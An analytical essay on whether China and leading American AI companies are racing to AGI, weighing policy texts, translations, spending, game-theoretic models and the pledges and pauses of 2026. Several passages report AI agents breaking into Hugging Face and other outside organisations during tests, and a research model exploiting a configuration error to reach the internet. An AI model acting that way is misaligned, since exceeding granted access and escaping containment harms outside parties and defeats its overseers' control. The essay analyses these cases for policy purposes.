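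A statement is better evidence of what a government wants when making it goes against that government's interests. Aggressive governments have good reason to present themselves as peaceful, but a government with no hostile aims usually gains little abroad by sounding aggressive. Openly stating a goal of dominance is therefore better evidence of ambition than a promise of friendship is of goodwill, although leaders also use aggressive language to win votes or larger budgets.

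*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts actions that serve as costly signals into four types, according to how the sender incurs the cost.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
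| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the cost | Licensing rules, or money spent on testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Continually, for as long as the commitment lasts | Regular verification of AI systems, or accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

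A public promise binds a government only if breaking it would hurt that government, and a successor may be able to cancel it. Instalment costs do more to calm the fear that a rival will change its mind, because the government sending the signal has to keep bearing them and others can see when it stops.

Even a real sacrifice is weak evidence of a government's intentions if a racing government would have made it too. Chinese companies need the state's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that Baidu had a demo of its ERNIE bot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence. The delay slowed Baidu down, and the lost time could not be recovered. But the Communist Party wants to control what chatbots tell citizens whether or not it is racing, and the rule delays public release,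 not laboratory research. The rule is good evidence that Beijing will sacrifice speed for political control, but we can infer little from it about how Beijing would treat a powerful system that only the state could use.

### The case that China is not racing to AGI

A government is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, only if it is organising the country to develop it first. A government can hope to have AGI without believing that it is near, and can believe that it is near without organising to develop it first. Much of the evidence that people cite on China bears on its government's hopes or beliefs rather than on whether it is racing.

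Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence does not support the American view that China is racing to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace largely agrees. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. He granted that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of achieving AGI.

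Their case rests largely on the government's instructions to its own officials. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI+ plan. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. Officials are to promote AI for crop breeding, tutoring, health assistance and care for the elderly, among many other uses.

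The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 for the period to 2030, follows the same approach. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article, puts the number at 30. On either count, AI has become far more important to the Chinese government. But the article also describes the new plan as focused on putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous one treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

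Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" at a time when Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one index. The government could have pointed to those models if it had wanted to boast of a race.

Such plans are better evidence than speeches to foreigners because they shape budgets and officials' incentives for years. If Beijing wanted ministries and provinces to race to AGI, it would have to tell them. It could have told only a few people and kept the project secret, but an AGI project would need so many chips, so much electricity and so many leading researchers that it would be hard to hide. The published plans would also be steering those same resources elsewhere.

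### Does the AI+ plan contain AGI targets?

Johnson (2025) reads the same documents the opposite way in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. He argues that Beijing wants both breakthroughs in general models and the spread of AI through the economy, and that the two aims support each other. Spreading AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while the breakthroughs would give China its own AGI. If he is right, a long list of factories, farms and hospitals is no evidence against a race, because a government racing to build AGI would have drawn one up too.

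This is a reasonable objection to inferring too much from the emphasis on applications. But if both AGI research and its absence count as signs of an AGI strategy, the argument needs some other test that could show it to be wrong. A government pursuing both applications and AGI should have written AGI into its targets somewhere, and Johnson claims that the AI+ plan "codified AGI-linked targets" into China's national benchmarks for modernisation.

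The text does not support him. The Chinese original of the plan, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), never uses 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. The plan's two numerical targets are for adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearables, so China could reach 90 per cent even if nobody ever built AGI. For 2035, the plan sets only a general aim of having fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

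Johnson also writes that the plan urges companies to build enterprises whose operating logic is "rooted in general intelligence". The Chinese phrase is 基于人工智能, "based on artificial intelligence", which does not include the word for "general". Elsewhere he infers that the emphasis on AI agents "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. Someone who thinks agents are a step towards AGI may find that plausible, but it is an interpretation of the targets, not something the State Council wrote.

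The plan covers research as well as applications. The State Council wants stronger research in basic theory, exploration of several technical routes, new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These goals show that Beijing does not mean to leave frontier research to others. They do not show that it is trying to reach AGI first, since a government could want all of them either to win a race or to get better models for its factories.

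### Translating 通用人工智能

Seven months later, the term missing from the AI+ plan, 通用人工智能, appeared in the Five-Year Plan. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong forum discussion, reproduces the sentence containing it. The sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical systems) and swarm intelligence, and ends with an instruction to explore paths for developing 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

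The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "general" or "in general use", and the dispute is over whether they describe how intelligent the system is or how many tasks it can do. In English, "AGI" usually implies intelligence at or above the human level, while "general-purpose AI" implies only that one system can handle many tasks, which chatbots already do.

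The state news agency Xinhua used the stronger wording, "artificial general intelligence", in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), its English report on the draft plan. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI" and contrasts the Chinese term with American definitions that emphasise human-like intelligence. Xinhua's choice makes it harder to call the AGI reading a foreign invention, but the translator may have used the standard English equivalent without asking the drafters what they meant.

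Earlier official usage supports both readings. In spring 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, called for developing 通用人工智能. A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk, an article in the party's newspaper *People's Daily* referred to that meeting and contrasted the term with specialised AI. The article was about systems that can do several tasks, not ones that can outthink people. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the term in its name and is backed by the city and two ministries, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities, so "AGI" is a fair translation in its case.

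Johnson traces the aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which includes research on models and theory of 通用人工智能. Later in the article he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name, so his account is unclear about when it entered policy. He also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 and industry-specific models, and he takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But 通用 is used there as the opposite of "industry-specific", so the natural translation of 通用大模型 is "general-purpose large models".

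The disputed translation of the phrase in China's 15th Five-Year Plan matters less to the question of a race than the dispute suggests. If the phrase means general-purpose AI, the plan does not mention AGI. Even if it means AGI, the government has told researchers to explore ways of reaching it, without setting a deadline or preferring a method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that scaling up current methods is the only way to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, left the term out.

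One detail does fit Johnson's account, in which local governments try out the idea of AGI before the central government adopts it. He quotes Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023, which called for exploring "new paths" to 通用人工智能, and the national plan of 2026 uses almost the same wording. But the city's measures also included shared computing power, open training data and platforms for evaluation, while the national plan attaches no programme to the phrase.

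### Local programmes and company leaders

Local governments in China do have programmes to develop general AI. Johnson lists a three-year plan for general AI in Anhui province, with subsidies for winning projects, and a Shanghai programme from April 2025 with separate lines of AGI research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), another CSET report, describes the most unusual of these efforts and calls AGI a goal of the national government. In 2021 the academy's Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for AGI under Chinese control. The next year a second group, led by Peking University, opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions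 of people. Its designers expect an AI that learns in this environment to come closer to general intelligence than one that learns only from text. They also expect officials to use the simulator to monitor people's movements and test the effects of policies.

The project, whose researchers use the slogan "small data, big tasks", weakens one of the main arguments against a race. If Chinese scientists are seeking AGI by a method that needs less computing power, the absence of a giant cluster of chips is weaker evidence that China is not racing.

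Wuhan is less convincing as evidence of a national race. Its AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024. About 400 Nvidia H100 chips could supply that at the numerical precision usual in AI training. Hannas and colleagues report that the city's computing centres together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s by the same measure, shared among many users. By then, American companies were building single clusters of 100,000. Some of the simulator's uses would also appeal to a government that wanted surveillance but had no interest in AGI. The project shows that Chinese institutions fund AGI research in several ways, but a restrained government with a large science budget might do the same.

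Company leaders are more explicit. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

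Johnson takes DeepSeek's success and Wu's remark as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI, which he could hold whatever the Politburo thinks. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a system that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Ben Murphy, a CSET translator, notes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. Companies may therefore pull the state towards AGI, or pursue it with the state's tolerance.

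### How Beijing uses its money and chips

Spending is harder to fake than rhetoric, but low spending may only mean that a government has less to spend. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. He attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to US export controls and limited capital. A government that wanted to race but lacked the resources would fall behind on these figures, and so would one with other priorities. How the Chinese government uses the resources it has is better evidence of what it wants.

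ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. Instead, the chips went to small data centres, many of which stood partly idle. In one funding round that listed AGI as a priority, the industry ministry asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips. A government that believed AGI was a few years away would have had a strong reason to concentrate the chips in large clusters.

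Beijing has since begun to pool computing power, so the claim that it does not needs qualifying. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan continues work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres. The plan also stops local officials from building centres without regard to demand or electricity supply. These measures are meant to reduce waste, and they benefit many users with ordinary tasks. Racing to AGI would instead require giving one or two developers an enormous share of the computing power. The plan also calls for exploring the construction of ultra-large clusters, and if the government builds them, who gets to use them will matter more than their size.

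Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence. After the United States relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200, China limited imports to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government in a short race would have wanted every H200 it could get, and turning them away just to feign indifference would have held back its own AI developers. The decision is less informative about a long race, because if Beijing expected AGI to take 15 years, it might well accept weaker chips now to be independent of American suppliers later.

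China's drive to make its own semiconductors, which Chan likens to the Manhattan Project, is similarly hard to interpret. The Five-Year Plan demands "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance but gives general AI a single clause, which suggests that Chinese leaders tell officials plainly when they consider something urgent. However, a country that wanted AGI and lacked chips would start with chips. China also needs chips for cars, telephones and weapons, and American export controls gave it reason to hurry whatever it thought of AGI.

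The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and funds AGI research among other things, but is not mobilising the country to reach AGI first. ChinaTalk reached much the same view in early 2025, after staging a debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic. The government's plans of August 2025 and March 2026 have not overturned that view.

This bears on the test for a real race. If Beijing is not racing to AGI while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, it seems unlikely to start merely because they stopped. That inference would fail if China is holding back only because it thinks it cannot win, since an American pause might then make winning look possible and lead China to start racing.

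### The United States as Beijing sees it

A Chinese analyst would find American documents less reassuring on the same questions. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Under the rule about statements against the speaker's interest, this is some evidence of what the government wants, because a government trying to calm its rival would not have written it.

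But the plan also had an American audience, and its next sentence describes a prize other than AGI, saying that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa points out how similar the two countries' plans are. The American plan lists "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a goal, while the Chinese plan uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions and calls for winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Officials in either country could find many alarming passages to quote from the other's plan.

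The clearest American call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but does not make policy. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation is weaker evidence than a statement of national intent, because the commission cannot spend the money or direct the companies. Beijing could still read it as such a statement because the commission is an official body. An American who treats a Chinese province's AGI plan as what the Politburo wants makes a similar mistake, although a province, unlike the commission, can fund its plans.

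Some Chinese writers take American programmes as evidence of a contest for dominance. Trivium China quotes an article published alongside the Five-Year Plan in *Study Times*, the journal of the party's main training school. To explain what "extraordinary measures" might mean, the article cited the US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and "Project Genesis", apparently the federal Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. It described these and Europe's chip subsidies as unconventional means of competing for "future industrial dominance". An American official would more likely describe the CHIPS Act as protection against dependence on foreign factories, and Chinese officials describe their own subsidies the same way.

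American policymakers also disagree about what winning means. Those who want the United States to build AGI first, such as the commission, fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Others mainly want the world to run on American chips, models and software. On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The two groups can disagree about selling Nvidia chips to China. Those who want wide adoption may welcome the sales because they take customers from Huawei, while those who expect a race to AGI may oppose them because the chips could help China win it.

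For Beijing, the US decision to relax export controls on the H200 chip is one of the more useful pieces of evidence about what Washington wants. If the United States were wholly devoted to reaching AGI first, it would be very unlikely to let its rival buy better chips. The decision suggests that those who want wide adoption have real influence, although it could also reflect lobbying by the companies that profit.

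How China should respond depends on which group prevails. If Americans want AGI first because they fear that China will get it, proof of Chinese restraint could remove their reason for haste. Such proof would matter less to those who want market share, since they would still be competing with Alibaba and Huawei for customers. But companies can compete for customers under common safety rules, as aircraft makers do, so this competition need not be a reason to neglect safety in the most dangerous systems.

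President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 suggest that he wants to race. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported his vow a few days later. He risked little by making these statements, and they pleased his supporters, so they are weak evidence of what he would do if China offered a slowdown that inspectors could check. In the same week he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, days after agreeing to a dialogue on AI with China. The accord should not reassure Beijing much, because it has no legal force and a president who wanted to race could have signed it just as easily.

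If the sceptics are right about China, the American position can be read in two ways. Washington may be hurrying because it wrongly believes that China is racing to AGI, in which case better information could slow it down. Or it may want dominance whatever China does, in which case the conflict is real and comes from the American side. The Action Plan's opening line fits either reading. A Chinese official who has to plan for the second, worse possibility will want more chips and better models, even if he has never thought about AGI.

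### Aims other than AGI

A government with no interest in AGI can still want to use AI to gain at other countries' expense. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese military's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI and autonomous systems. Chan, who denies that Beijing's goal is AGI, told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Drones that choose their own targets and software that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks would matter in a war over Taiwan even if they couldn't match people at most intellectual work.

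Economic aims can conflict too. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan's "extraordinary measures" serve a bid for global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. If China came to dominate robot manufacturing as thoroughly as it dominates solar panels, other countries might depend on it for their factories and eventually for their armies. An agreement to go slowly towards AGI would not resolve that rivalry, so American officials who fear Chinese factories more than Chinese superintelligence would have little reason to accept it as a settlement.

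Chinese aims could also change faster than a five-year plan suggests. Trivium China notes that AI agents became popular only a few months before the plan appeared, yet the plan included them. A convincing American advance towards AGI could change Chinese leaders' aims just as quickly. In early 2025 ChinaTalk named a radical centralisation of resources and a change of tone in public statements as signs to watch for. An American president who wanted to reassure Beijing would face a similar problem, because American aims could change when his successor takes office in January 2029, two years before the Chinese plan ends.

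## Judging what AI companies want

The US government has not told American companies how fast to develop AI, so they largely set their own pace. They compete for customers, investment, researchers and chips, and success in one helps in the others. A better model attracts customers, growing sales attract investors, and the new investment pays for the chips and researchers the next model needs. A company that falls behind may therefore lose far more than a year's sales. Some founders also want to reach AGI first because they don't trust anyone else with it.

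But every company would suffer if one of them caused a catastrophe. Any company's staff could be among the victims, and governments would probably impose harsh rules on the whole industry, including careful companies. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, although none of Italy's reactors shared the Soviet design.

A company can want to beat its rivals and also want nobody to cause a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gains 10 by racing while its rival holds back, and loses 20 by holding back while its rival races. If both do the same thing, their market shares don't change. Each company that races adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which every company would lose D, so racing adds 0.05D to a company's own expected loss. If D is 100, the added loss is only 5, and the company races whatever its rival does. Both would be better off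 if both held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 300, the added loss is 15. The company then holds back if it is sure its rival will, but races if its rival races, which makes this an assurance game.

D includes only what the company would lose. A disaster can do far more damage than the company that caused it could pay for, so two companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the risks of a race between them far outweigh the benefits for everyone else.

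A company that trails its rivals has another reason to refuse a slowdown, because it would stay behind. If D is 100 and the chance to overtake in a joint race is worth 15 to the company, that is more than the expected loss of 10 when two companies race. The company therefore prefers a joint race to joint restraint, and the result is deadlock.

### OpenAI's fear of Google

OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared a rival. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's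 *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recorded Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create "an AGI dictatorship".

These passages show what Musk feared but offer little evidence that Hassabis wanted it. Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the laboratory "absolute rubbish". In his account, published by The Decoder (2024), DeepMind's researchers were simply scientists who had opened their labs to Musk and others, and the visitors abused that openness. De Freitas is hardly neutral, and knowing his colleagues' motives would not tell us what Google might do with AGI. But if he is right about the visits, OpenAI's founders were not reassured even after seeing their rival more closely than most companies can.

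DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010, before OpenAI existed, so it clearly wanted AGI for its own reasons. It might still have accepted a slower pace if others had done the same. Altman's argument didn't depend on whether DeepMind would have slowed down, because he assumed that someone would build AGI in any case and asked only who it should be.

The founders soon had the same fear about Musk, a fellow founder. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in 2017 Sutskever and a colleague warned him that OpenAI's planned structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". People who feared anyone having sole control of AGI would have feared DeepMind whether or not Hassabis was hungry for power, so their alarm is weak evidence about him. Readers of the emails disagree about how carefully the founders reasoned. One commenter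 on *OpenAI Email Archives* inferred from the lack of recorded debate that they were improvising. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book on superintelligence and met him in 2015. Even if the founders had thought hard about AGI, they could still have known little about DeepMind's intentions.

Competing with Google also meant that OpenAI needed far more money. In late 2015 the founders planned to offer a base salary of $175,000 while hearing that DeepMind had plans of its own, according to Business Insider. Musk later wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". As a non-profit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reports. The founders had set out to keep AGI from a giant company, but they now needed funding on the scale of a giant company's from investors, who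 expect a return whatever the founders' original motive.

To reduce the danger of a race, OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would give up a lot by keeping this promise, but it decides which projects are careful enough to qualify. That makes the promise worth little in an industry whose companies were founded by people who distrusted the others. OpenAI's founders had not trusted Google, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company founded Anthropic.

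### What a pledge can reveal

In 2026 the leading American companies began to say that AI development should slow down. The table compares what companies would do in each of the three games.

| Step | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap promise | Any company may make it | Any company may make it | Any company may make it |
| A costly pause that rivals have not matched | Only from a company that trusts its rivals enough | No | No |
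| A costly pause that rivals are visibly matching | Yes | No, unless someone punishes cheating | No |
| A law that slows everyone equally | Companies support it | Companies support it | At least one company objects |

The table leaves out pauses that are in a company's own interest whatever its rivals do. For example, a company that cannot contain its own models may stop to repair its systems, just as an airline may ground a faulty aircraft while its competitors keep flying.

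### From Anthropic's policy to the White House accord

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic lost some of its reputation for caution but avoided a possibly much larger loss later. Its rivals were not showing similar restraint. The change is consistent with all three games, since Anthropic may simply have expected its rivals to race.

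Under its new rule, Anthropic is prepared to pause if it is ahead, whereas OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing if a careful rival was ahead. If both companies kept to these terms and OpenAI trusted Anthropic, a clear Anthropic lead would end the race between them. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so neither company's condition is likely to be met.

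Anthropic's policy depends on its lead, so we can't infer from it what Anthropic would do if its rivals slowed down. The company addressed that more directly in June, when it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the pledge at the time as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would always refuse. The pledge has exactly the form that an assurance game calls for, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make it just as easily if it expected a rival to refuse.

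In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing required little sacrifice, and they asked for the ability to slow down later, so their signatures are consistent with all three games. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would be valuable in an assurance game.

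The letter also affects the competition for staff. If researchers prefer careful employers, being careful helps a company recruit, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. But this depends on recruits being able to see the practices, and thezvi objects that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race to superintelligence.

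The summer's pauses followed security failures. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

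Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He also noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Without one, the two companies' pauses look like separate repairs made in parallel. Both companies lost time, but neither had made its pause depend on the other's, and each had a reason to stop even if the other carried on.

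OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models, and it later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. Anthropic did not pause, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It must have prepared that model well before this incident, so the release is not evidence that Anthropic took advantage of it. All three games predict that a company will repair a leak like this one.

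On 12 September, before that second pause, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

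Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would give up sales but keep its place in the race, because its hidden models could still help to build the next ones.

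Admitting evaluators is riskier for a company than endorsing an essay, since they may see trade secrets and report embarrassing failures. Altman's matching pledge fits an assurance game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same pledge and then limit what the evaluators could see. By December thezvi judged that the companies were doing useful things but had not provided the full access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect intellectual property. METR, which tests AI systems, had people inside Anthropic from August to the end of October. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. These limits on access fit a prisoner's dilemma slightly better, although a company that sincerely wanted restraint would also have secrets to protect.

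The companies did not agree on limits to the pace of AI development, but that is weak evidence that they would refuse such limits, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

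Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days after the essay appeared. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of one of its own models. A company trying to catch up would say this in deadlock, because a general slowdown would preserve its rivals' lead. But Zuckerberg may also think that the danger is smaller, or that each company can judge for itself when to wait. He risked little by disagreeing, and Meta's delay is some evidence that it would not accept every risk to keep racing.

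Meta was also one of the six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord provides for an outside auditor and a board committee but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Hiring an auditor costs these companies very little, so a company in any of the three games could sign. Zuckerberg and Amodei both signed after disagreeing about a slowdown, which is a good reason not to read the accord as a promise to slow down.

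### What happened after early October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had blocked internet access, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company ended the pause because it considered its repairs complete, not in response to a rival.

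None of the leaders had stopped selling better models by the end of November, whatever they had endorsed in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. thezvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 the same month.

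Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next large run of pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of later ones, though the wait does not apply to safety work.

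Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The figures differ because a model may appear six weeks late while the research behind it loses far less time, since smaller experiments continue. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

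According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them. For a company that competes for scarce researchers, this may be a greater sacrifice than the six weeks.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and was presenting a natural gap as a pause. Tech Trenches similarly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. But it judges that some delay did occur, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay harder to fake than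 if Anthropic had announced it only in an essay, although Anthropic still chooses when it ends.

No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI also began publishing how well its models predict text, which it regards as the best available measure of their progress, and asked others to do the same. Publishing these results reveals commercially sensitive information and would help companies see whether others were slowing down. It would also show companies when they were nearly level, which can make a race more dangerous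 in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic's delay is the year's best evidence for an assurance game, since a company set on racing whatever its rivals did would not be expected to delay unless an incident forced it to. The evidence is modest, because Anthropic may have given up very little by delaying. The most informative case in the table, a pause in which rivals give up a lot and can see one another doing so, had still not occurred.

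### Why the companies might ask for a slowdown

The companies' own incidents explain the OpenAI pauses well, but they explain Anthropic's winter delay less well if Amodei is telling the truth about it. The summer's break-ins may still have persuaded him to prepare for the next failure.

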